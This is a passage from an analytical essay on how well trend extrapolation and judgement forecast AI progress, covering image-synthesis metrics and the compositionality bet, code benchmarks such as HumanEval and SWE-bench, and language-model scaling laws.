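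Erdil concludes that extrapolation often works better for predicting the rate of progress on tasks AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't do, he recommends reasoning from their difficulty, using evidence such as the computing power of the human brain and the amount of training data available. This advice is easier to follow in hindsight. Someone in 2016 might have reasoned that image synthesis was feasible because the web was full of captioned pictures, but it's hard to see how they could have predicted from this that it would arrive in 2022 rather than 2019 or 2030.

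The reactions to DALL-E 2 are much better documented. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, described several of them in May 2022 in *Horse rides astronaut*. Forty-five minutes after announcing the system, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that artificial general intelligence was going to be "wild". *Technology Review* called its picture of an astronaut on a horse a milestone. Marcus admitted that even "a hardened skeptic like myself" couldn't help being amazed. But people can be amazed by something they thought fairly likely, and none of these reactions came with an earlier estimate of how likely such a system was. The Metaculus essay had no direct forecast to use either.

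Early users also noticed the system's mistakes. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, tried 14 deliberately difficult prompts and got ten pictures for each. At least one picture was completely right for five of the prompts, but no prompt produced ten correct pictures. In June the programmer Simon Willison asked for a stained-glass pelican in a waistcoat, and the system drew the pelican very well but left out the waistcoat.

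### What FID measures

The usual score for image synthesis came a year after Ng's table. Heusel and colleagues defined the Fréchet inception distance (FID) in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). To calculate it, researchers run a large set of real pictures and a large set of generated ones through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and record the features it computes for each picture. They then summarise each set by the mean and covariance of its features:

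FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½)

Here m and C are the mean and covariance for the generated pictures, m_w and C_w are those for the real pictures, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower scores are better.

The formula doesn't contain the captions. If someone shuffled the generated pictures so that every caption had the wrong one, the FID would stay exactly the same. The scores that Yu and colleagues collected for MS-COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with short captions, include an extreme case:

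| Source of the pictures | Announced | Design | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | January 2021 | Autoregressive | About 28 |
| GLIDE (OpenAI) | December 2021 | Diffusion | 12.24 |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Diffusion | 10.39 |
| Imagen | May 2022 | Diffusion | 7.27 |
| Parti | June 2022 | Autoregressive | 7.23 |
| Real photographs chosen at random | – | – | 2.47 |

Photographs that have nothing to do with the captions get better FID scores than every system, so FID doesn't measure how well a picture matches its caption. It isn't a reliable measure of realism either. Yu and colleagues searched their training data for the photograph that best matched each caption. These photographs scored 17.97, far worse than Parti, probably because the search often returned the same photograph for similar captions and the set had too little variety. Human raters nevertheless found them slightly more realistic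 than Parti's pictures, by 54.8% to 45.2%.

An older system, XMC-GAN, had an FID score of 9.33 after training on the benchmark's own pictures. That is slightly better than DALL-E 2, which had no such training, and only about two points behind Parti. But raters judged Parti's pictures more realistic than XMC-GAN's 91.7% of the time. Yu and colleagues warn researchers not to rely on FID alone.

A trend line through these scores would have been little use to a forecaster. The best score fell from 28 to about 7 in 17 months, halving roughly every nine months. At that pace it would have passed the random photographs' score of 2.47 in the summer of 2023, but the forecaster still would not have known whether a system could put the waistcoat on the pelican. The forecaster would also have had to choose which systems to include. CogView, which resembled DALL-E, scored 27.1 and its successor 24.0, so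 a line through that family alone would have shown slow progress.

By 2022 researchers could roughly score how well a generated picture matched its prompt. They had another model describe the picture and compared that description with the prompt. On one version of this measure, random photographs scored 4.8, Parti 83.9 and the benchmark's own photographs 108.3. The measure came too late to provide a trend, and it depends on how well the second model can describe pictures.

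### What a reader could have predicted in October 2020

The best quantitative evidence appeared less than three months before DALL-E. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models of many sizes at OpenAI on pictures, video, mathematics, and pictures with captions. They measured the loss, the error a model makes in predicting its data, and found that it fell smoothly as models grew, as others had already found for language. The curve had the same form in each field:

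L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. For pictures made from captions, L∞ was 2.0, N₀ was 5,100 and α was 0.16. A model with one billion parameters should therefore have a loss of about 2.14, and one with ten billion about 2.10. Each tenfold increase in size reduces the difference between the loss and L∞ by 31%.

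A reader could have predicted from the paper that larger models would model captioned pictures better, and by how much. The paper also revealed that OpenAI was training text-to-image models. Aditya Ramesh and Alec Radford, who advised on that work, were among DALL-E's creators. This information was probably a better clue to DALL-E than any of the fitted constants.

The curve didn't show how good a picture would look at a loss of 2.10, because nobody had matched loss values to pictures that people would find good. The captioned pictures in the experiments were also only 32 pixels wide, about the size of a desktop icon. Some of the projections suggested slow progress. Henighan and colleagues estimated that their largest text-to-image models used about 10% of the information in a caption, and that using 20% would take about three trillion parameters. They assumed that the share grows with the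 logarithm of model size, so a model with 20 billion parameters, the size of Parti, would use about 14%.

That seems far too little for a picture with several correctly placed objects, yet Parti could often draw one. This doesn't refute the projection, because nobody measured the same quantity for Parti, and much of the text in the 2020 data was barely related to its picture. Still, a reader could easily have drawn a pessimistic conclusion from an accurate trend. The fitted curves also covered only autoregressive models, while the two systems that caused most of the excitement in spring 2022 used diffusion.

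### Parti at four sizes

Parti offers a cleaner test of scaling because Yu and colleagues trained four sizes of the model on the same mixture of data, with the same visual vocabulary, and published the FID of each. This allows a small hindcast, with a curve fitted to the scores of the three smaller models used to predict the score of the largest.

| Parameters | FID | Power law fitted to the first three | Power law plus a constant, fitted to the first three |
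|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 | – | – |
| 750 million | 10.71 | – | – |
| 3 billion | 8.10 | – | – |
| 20 billion | 7.23 | 4.9 | 7.15 |

The curve with a constant is almost exactly right, while the plain power law is much too optimistic. The curve with a constant has three adjustable numbers and passes through three points, so its fit to them is not evidence for it, and a single success may be luck. But Henighan and colleagues had used the same form for the loss, which would have given a forecaster a reason to choose it beforehand.

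The fitted constant of 6.9 suggests that a still larger Parti would hardly have improved on FID. That may be true, but it would have been a poor guide to what people would notice. Between 3 and 20 billion parameters, FID improved by less than a point, yet on a harder set of prompts raters judged that the larger model's pictures matched the prompt better 62.7% of the time. Its advantage was especially clear on prompts that asked for writing in the picture. The largest model could put "Welcome Friends!" on a sign held by a kangaroo, while the smaller ones struggled with the letters.

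All four results came out in June 2022, after DALL-E 2 and Imagen, so nobody could have used them to predict either system. They also relate quality to model size rather than to time, so predicting a date from them would have required a separate forecast of when a company would train a large enough model.

### The bet between Alexander and Vitor

The most specific public forecast about image synthesis is a bet from June 2022. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, had been designing stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2 and found that it mixed up the elements when a prompt described several. When he asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half woman and half raven. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality. Alexander expected such problems to go away with "a few months of future research". A commenter named Vitor replied that solving them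 required a real model of the world and seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

They agreed on five prompts, which Alexander lists in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). One was for an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, and another was for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. On 1 June 2025 the best available system would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was right in every detail. Robots could replace humans in the pictures, because some systems refused to draw people, and the writer Gwern would settle disputes.

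In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander described his forecast as crude pattern-matching. Marcus had published nine prompts that the language model GPT-2 got wrong and six that the first GPT-3 got wrong. When Alexander tried them on a newer OpenAI model, it got between five and seven of the nine right, and about four and a half of the six. He therefore expected a larger but otherwise similar "DALL-E-3" to fix DALL-E 2's mistakes within a year or two. This was trend extrapolation of a sort, though from only two cases and from text rather than pictures. Vitor based his forecast on a judgement about what the task required.

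Three months later Alexander announced that he had won. A reader who worked at Google had run the prompts on Google's unreleased systems, and Alexander gave one of them, Imagen, three points out of five. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, then had ten people rate the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat, but the ten split evenly over whether a globe near the llama's tail was a bell, and none thought the robot in the cathedral looked like a farmer. In a blind comparison, 20 raters preferred Imagen's pictures for three prompts and DALL-E 2's for the other two. Alexander, who had given DALL-E 2 no points, withdrew his claim to have won.

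| Pictures from | System | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, later 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| September 2022 | Parti | 2 | Alexander |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, argued that five prompts were far too few, that Alexander had tried several systems and celebrated the best, and that ten attempts per prompt made the test too easy. Arithmetic supports the last point. A system with only a 10% chance of getting each picture right has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success in ten attempts, and therefore about a 77% chance of passing three or more of the five prompts, which is enough to win the bet.

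Marcus would have preferred Winoground, a benchmark of 1,600 items in which models match pictures to captions that use the same words in a different order. Humans got about 90% right, and no model did much better than chance. But Winoground doesn't test image generation, so its scores wouldn't have settled this bet. Alexander replied that Google had not set him up, since he had begged for someone to run the prompts. He accepted Marcus's point that five examples can prove little, but still thought the result was "some evidence" that ordinary progress was enough.

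The bet also led to some of the few scored forecasts about image synthesis, and they were too optimistic. In December 2022 forecasters began to predict whether any system would satisfy Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, by the end of 2023. Alexander reports that prediction markets put the chance at 62%. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) lists an undated community prediction of 90% from 85 forecasters. Chen gave DALL-E 3 two out of five, one short of the three needed, so the forecasts had Brier scores of 0.38 and 0.81. Some traders were furious with him, and their anger may have been justified, since a stricter or more lenient judge could easily have changed the count by one.

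GPT-4o passed all five prompts in June 2025, and Gwern confirmed that Alexander had won. Alexander's extrapolation held within the three-year deadline, but his shorter forecasts were too optimistic. What he expected in a "few months" took about two and a half years, even by his own marking, and the real DALL-E 3 failed. Vitor was wrong about the bet, but it is harder to say whether he was also wrong that the task needs a model of the world, because the bet only tested what the systems could draw.

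Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so companies might have trained on them or on similar ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because DALL-E 3 had failed the same prompts after they had been public for well over a year. Marcus also found that GPT-4o could draw a new prompt, a scientist at a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee. But within minutes he found new failures too. GPT-4o failed four times in a row to draw a line of five characters that included a one-armed person and a three-headed bear. Alexander had also reported that it failed a more complicated prompt of his own.

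Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Systems have improved since then. In April 2026, Willison (2026) shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. A horse riding an astronaut had been Marcus's main example in 2022 of what Imagen got wrong. One selected picture can't settle his forecast, which is about how easily a critic can find failures, and he didn't specify how many prompts a critic may try.

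## Code generation: from short functions to whole repositories

Code generation is easier to score than image synthesis because a program either passes a test or fails it. People who call progress in code generation surprising may mean that AI could write code at all, that its scores then rose so fast, or that it took over so much of programmers' practical work. Most recorded forecasts are about the first of these.

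### Forecasts made before Codex

Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) collected forecasts from 170 people from 31 December 2016 until it closed on 1 January 2020, a few months before OpenAI published GPT-3. Their median date was 16 November 2026, and half of the probability lay between March 2023 and July 2032. The question resolved as 7 July 2021, more than five years before the median date and in the same month that OpenAI published its paper on Codex, a language model trained to write code.

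The essayist who tallied AI milestones for Metaculus called this an unequivocal surprise. That is less clear from the published quartiles, which put July 2021 below the 25th percentile but don't show whether it was also below the 5th. The community's baseline score on the question was 9.3, slightly better than the zero for spreading the probability evenly over the whole range. The same essayist thought Codex could rarely write working code for anything non-trivial, so a stricter reading of "programs write programs" would have given a later date and a smaller surprise.

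One result arriving earlier than forecast is also weak evidence that forecasters generally underestimated the pace of progress. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that, of 16 resolved AI questions with numerical answers, eight had outcomes that were faster or less safe than Metaculus predicted, and eight had outcomes that were slower or safer.

AI researchers seem to have been about as late as the public. Those surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write Python code for algorithms like quicksort in 2026, but it did so in 2021, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. OpenAI's staff had better information. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) recall in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that GPT-3 could already write simple Python programs without specific training for code, so they thought a specialised model could do far more. They collected Codex's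 training data in May 2020, over a year before their paper came out.

### HumanEval and the first scores

Codex is a GPT model that Chen and colleagues trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from the code-sharing website GitHub. To test it, they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. For each problem, the model receives the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, then writes the rest. The researchers ran the resulting code against an average of 7.7 tests per problem. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many existing problems, which the model might have memorised.

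The score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, researchers generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three pass, pass@1 is 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The more obvious formula, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 83%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. They generated 200 attempts per problem and averaged the result over all 164 problems.

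| Model | Parameters | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | Up to 12 billion | About 0% | About 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

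The large gain from extra attempts comes from problems that Codex solved only occasionally. On one of the paper's examples, the largest model succeeded once in 200 tries. At that rate, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of including a success. Extra attempts help a user only if something can pick out the right answer. Without tests to choose with, Chen and colleagues took the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability. This method raised the score from 37.7% to 44.5% for a version of Codex that they had trained further on standalone functions, while a perfect choice among the 100 attempts would have reached 77.5%.

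Scores rose smoothly with model size, which allows another small hindcast. A straight line fitted to the seven smaller Codex models, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts 27% for the largest. The line rises about nine points for each tenfold increase in size. The largest model actually scored 28.8%. Chen and colleagues describe the relationship as an S-curve, but an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% predicts between 35% and 43%, depending on the fit. OpenAI later forecast GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval from much smaller models.

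Model size stopped being a good guide to scores once better training began raising them far more than size alone would have. The same straight line would put a model with 34 billion parameters at about 31%, but *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists one of that size, Phind's version of Code Llama, at 69.5%. It also lists a Code Llama with only 7 billion parameters at 38.4%.

### What a forecaster could have extrapolated in 2020

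HumanEval did not exist in 2020, so forecasters had no series of scores to extend. Even if it had existed, the scores would have been near zero and shown no trend. A model that solves 1% of problems has about a one-in-five chance of solving none of the 164 with one attempt at each, so it could easily score the same as a model a hundred times worse. Measuring many attempts per problem would have helped distinguish weak models. The smallest GPT-Neo solved 0.75% of the problems with one attempt and 3% within 100, which is enough to compare it with a larger model. But the GPT-3 family scored near zero even with many attempts.

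A forecaster could have extrapolated the loss, which other researchers had shown to fall predictably with size for ordinary text. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for code, with each tenfold increase in parameters cutting the loss by about 26%. But the forecaster would have had trouble converting a loss into a number of working programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) warns that loss is a poor proxy for the share of problems a model solves, and in 2020 nobody had published loss and solve rates together for code.

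The best public evidence for forecasting Codex's score came from GPT-Neo and GPT-J, released in the months before Codex. About 8% of their training text was code from GitHub, and they were the first GPT-style models outside OpenAI to show clear ability on this kind of problem. Extending the improvement from GPT-Neo to GPT-J predicts that a model with 12 billion parameters would solve about 16% of the problems, a little over half of what Codex solved. The rest came from OpenAI's decision to train Codex on code. A Codex model with 300 million parameters did about as well as GPT-J, which had 20 times as many. A forecaster could reasonably have expected somebody to try this, but could not have predicted when from a trend in model size.

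Judgement and extrapolation failed for different reasons. Metaculus forecasters predicted a date that was several years too late. Someone who relied only on a fitted curve would have had no forecast until a few months before the event.

### AlphaCode against human programmers

Codex did badly on longer problems. On APPS, an older set of programming problems, Chen and colleagues found that it solved 0.02% of the competition-level ones at the first attempt and 3.2% within 1,000 attempts. When they asked it for programs that carry out several simple operations in a row, each extra operation cut its pass rate by a factor of two to three. At a factor of 2.5, five more operations make success about a hundred times less likely. Extending that trend would have suggested that complete programs were a long way off.

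AlphaCode, which DeepMind presented in early 2022, wrote complete programs for contest problems. Li and colleagues tested it on ten contests that Codeforces, a programming competition website, had held in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%. AlphaCode had not competed live, so this figure relies on an assumed time penalty, and the average ranges from 48.4% under the most favourable assumptions to 77.2% under the least. Li and colleagues estimated its Codeforces rating at 1238, higher than 72% of recently active users. They suggest that the two percentages differ because stronger programmers enter more contests.

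Much of this came from generating an enormous number of programs and selecting among them. A stripped-down AlphaCode performed about as well as Codex on HumanEval. The full system generated up to a million programs per problem and discarded the more than 99% that failed the examples in the problem statement. It then grouped the rest by how they behaved on new inputs and submitted at most ten. The largest model solved 16.9% of the problems in a validation set with 1,000 programs per problem, 23.9% with 10,000, 28.2% with 100,000 and 31.8% with a million. Extrapolating the 7-point gain from the first tenfold increase would have predicted 38% at a million.

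Contest ratings, like the chess ratings that Russell and Norvig extrapolated, put humans and machines on one scale. But AlphaCode was, as far as Li and colleagues knew, the first system to compete with humans in such contests, so there was only one data point and no trend to extrapolate. The earlier solve rates of 1–5% came from datasets in which 30–60% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong.

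Forecasters didn't overreact to AlphaCode. On the Metaculus question *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024), 489 people put the chance at about 1%, and no AI won.

### The rise of SWE-bench scores

HumanEval and contest problems involve writing a new program from scratch, while most professional programming means changing existing software. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tests this with problems from 12 public Python projects. The model gets a real bug report or feature request, along with the project's files from before it was resolved, and must write the change. The model, which never sees the tests, passes if its version satisfies those that failed before the original fix and doesn't break those that already passed.

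The best model in the first results solved 1.96% of the problems. In August 2024 OpenAI published a subset called SWE-bench Verified, on which the best score was 33.2%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives 74.9% for about August 2025 and 80.9% for February 2026.

The first two scores are not strictly comparable. Some of the original tests rejected correct repairs, and some problems were described too vaguely to solve. For the Verified set, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 without such faults. Removing unfair problems raises a model's score even if the model stays the same. Scores also depend on the software around a model, which determines how the model searches files and runs commands. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it uses 484 of the 500 problems and substantially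 upgraded this software in February 2026.

If one ignores the mismatch, the first two scores are enough to draw several curves:

| Rule fitted to October 2023 and August 2024 | Forecast for August 2025 | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 33% | 33% |
| Straight line | 71% | 89% |
| Exponential | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 96% | 99% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 84% | 81% | 83% |
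| **Actual best score** | **74.9%** | **80.9%** |

The straight line was very accurate for a year and then overestimated progress. It would have been hard to prefer it in advance, since an S-curve is the usual choice for a percentage and two points leave no way to estimate an error. Anyone using any of these curves except the first would have expected most of the problems to be solved within about a year. So people who extended the trend should have been much less surprised by the speed of the rise than people who looked at the 1.96% and thought about how hard the task was.

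The last curve in the table depends most on the share of faulty problems in Verified, which nobody knew in 2024. People could find it only by reading the problems. OpenAI later examined 138 Verified problems, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. If no system could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

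### Why OpenAI dropped the Verified set

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the Verified set in February 2026 and advised other companies to do the same, partly because some of the tests were flawed. In 35.5% of the examined problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One of them imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that these flaws arise because programmers write such tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and not to judge every possible solution.

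The other reason was contamination, meaning that the problems or answers had been in the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem from its identification number alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, it worked out the required parameter from memorized release notes for the project.

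Flawed tests lower the scores and contamination raises them, and nobody has measured either effect precisely enough to correct for both. The 84% ceiling is only approximate, because a model that remembers the answer can pass an unfair test. These errors also make the slowdown after August 2025 poor evidence that models were improving more slowly. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher describes two models from around that time, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, as "both significantly above my expectation". The researcher reported this surprise afterwards, but it suggests that progress continued where the benchmark could no longer measure it.

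### Code written and software released

A repair that passes the tests isn't necessarily good enough to use. METR, a research organisation that also measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after a correction for their inconsistency. METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit, because the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to criticism and try again. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

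The best evidence on finished software comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that carry out a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

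| What they counted | Change after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. For example, if code and human effort counted equally in a single stage of production, doubling the code would raise output by 21% at that elasticity, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

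The study is observational, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They could not observe software that companies write for internal use and could judge quality only indirectly. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

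Other studies found mixed results. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that coding agents raised commits by 36% in projects that had not used AI tools before, with no clear gain in projects that had. The code became more complex in both groups, by 35% and 43%. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, along with studies that found gains of 35–40%.

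A forecaster who treated SWE-bench scores as a measure of work done would have expected releases to increase by far more than 30% by 2026. That forecaster would have been surprised by how little had changed, which doesn't fit the surprise people usually report about AI and programming. The gap between scores and releases may narrow as agents take on larger tasks. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. In a small but growing share of cases, one contributor's output for a single day would have taken an experienced programmer without AI more than 24 hours. These times are estimates from three AI models. The repository also belongs to a company that builds the tools, so results may differ considerably in other projects.

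## Scaling laws: predicting ability from computing power

Image synthesis and code generation had no long series of task scores before their breakthroughs, but from 2020 researchers could plot loss against model size, data and training compute. To forecast an ability from such a curve, a forecaster has to estimate how much training compute the available money will buy, what loss that compute will produce, what task score that loss implies, and how useful a model with that score will be in practice. An error in one estimate carries over to the next.

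Converting money into compute is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A dollar then buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. DeepMind used nearly 6 × 10²³ operations to train Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, so repeating that run at these prices would cost about $800,000. It is harder to predict how much a company will decide to spend, and scaling laws don't help with that. Nobody has a formula for the last step either, and the GitHub figures on code and releases suggest that much can be lost in that step.

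### From compute to loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed three power laws:

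L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C is the training compute, assuming the developer uses it optimally. The fitted constants are N_c = 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters, D_c = 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens and C_c = 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each law applies when its quantity is the only one limiting the model.

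Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times as much compute lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. These returns are small, but the trend was very regular and held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, a much longer record than any AI benchmark offers. The formulas imply that the loss of a large enough model would approach zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening but warned that it eventually had to.

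If the model and the data are both limited, the laws combine into one:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^0.8 + D_c/D]^0.095

The exponent 0.8 is 0.076 divided by 0.095. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a company can use a formula like this to divide its compute between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a company with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first because the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters. Kaplan's group reasoned that larger models learn more from each token. Developers then trained very large models on roughly the same amount of text, the largest of which had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

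### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a different curve:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best division of compute in two other ways, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute.

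They give two reasons for the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues. First, developers adjust a model by smaller and smaller amounts during training, and the model does best if this reduction ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs, which made shorter training look less effective than it could have been. Second, most of their models were very small, many with under 100 million parameters, and the relation between compute and the lowest achievable loss is slightly curved. Lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest of the new runs gave different projections.

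The new fit also contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart that showed loss by colour, and found that the published curve didn't fit them. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early, because the team had averaged the errors instead of adding them. The team had also rounded the constants too much. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Error ranges as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

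The table applies all three fits to Chinchilla and to Gopher, an older DeepMind model that used about the same amount of compute. The constants are unrounded where available.

| Fit | Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.00 | 1.97 |

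The losses in the top row are based on different text and different tokens, so only their order is informative. That order is wrong, because Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large public collection. Kaplan's formula fitted its original data very well, but Gopher is almost 200 times larger than the largest model in that data. Someone who trusted the formula would have correctly expected more compute to help but chosen the wrong model to train.

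The correction matters more the further one extrapolates. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, which would need about 200 times Chinchilla's compute, Hoffmann's constants give a loss of 1.79 and the corrected ones 1.88. The 1.79 is slightly below the corrected value of E, the loss that no model could beat, although that value has a standard error of 0.03.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the Chinchilla formula extrapolates to runs with up to 1,024 times more compute than those used to fit it. The error was more than ten times larger on the new runs. Based on how the error is defined, the typical miss was roughly 1% of the loss on the fitted runs and 9% on the new ones. A 9% miss is nearly as large as the 11% reduction in loss that Kaplan's law predicts from ten times more compute.

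### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best public test of a scaling law on a large commercial model is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training started, OpenAI predicted its final loss from smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve was L(C) = aC^b + c, where a, b and c are fitted constants and c is again a floor. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

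OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval's short programming problems. These forecasts used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI recorded them before training finished. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the score itself:

−(average of ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are positive fitted constants. If this average is 4 for a model with a millionth of the final compute and 2 for one with a thousandth, each thousandfold increase in compute halves it, so the forecast for the full model is 1. These averages correspond to typical pass rates of 14% for the model with a thousandth of the compute, 2% for the smaller one and 37% for the full model. A forecaster who looked only at the percentages and repeated the last gain of 12 points would predict 26% for the full model.

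OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It says its forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

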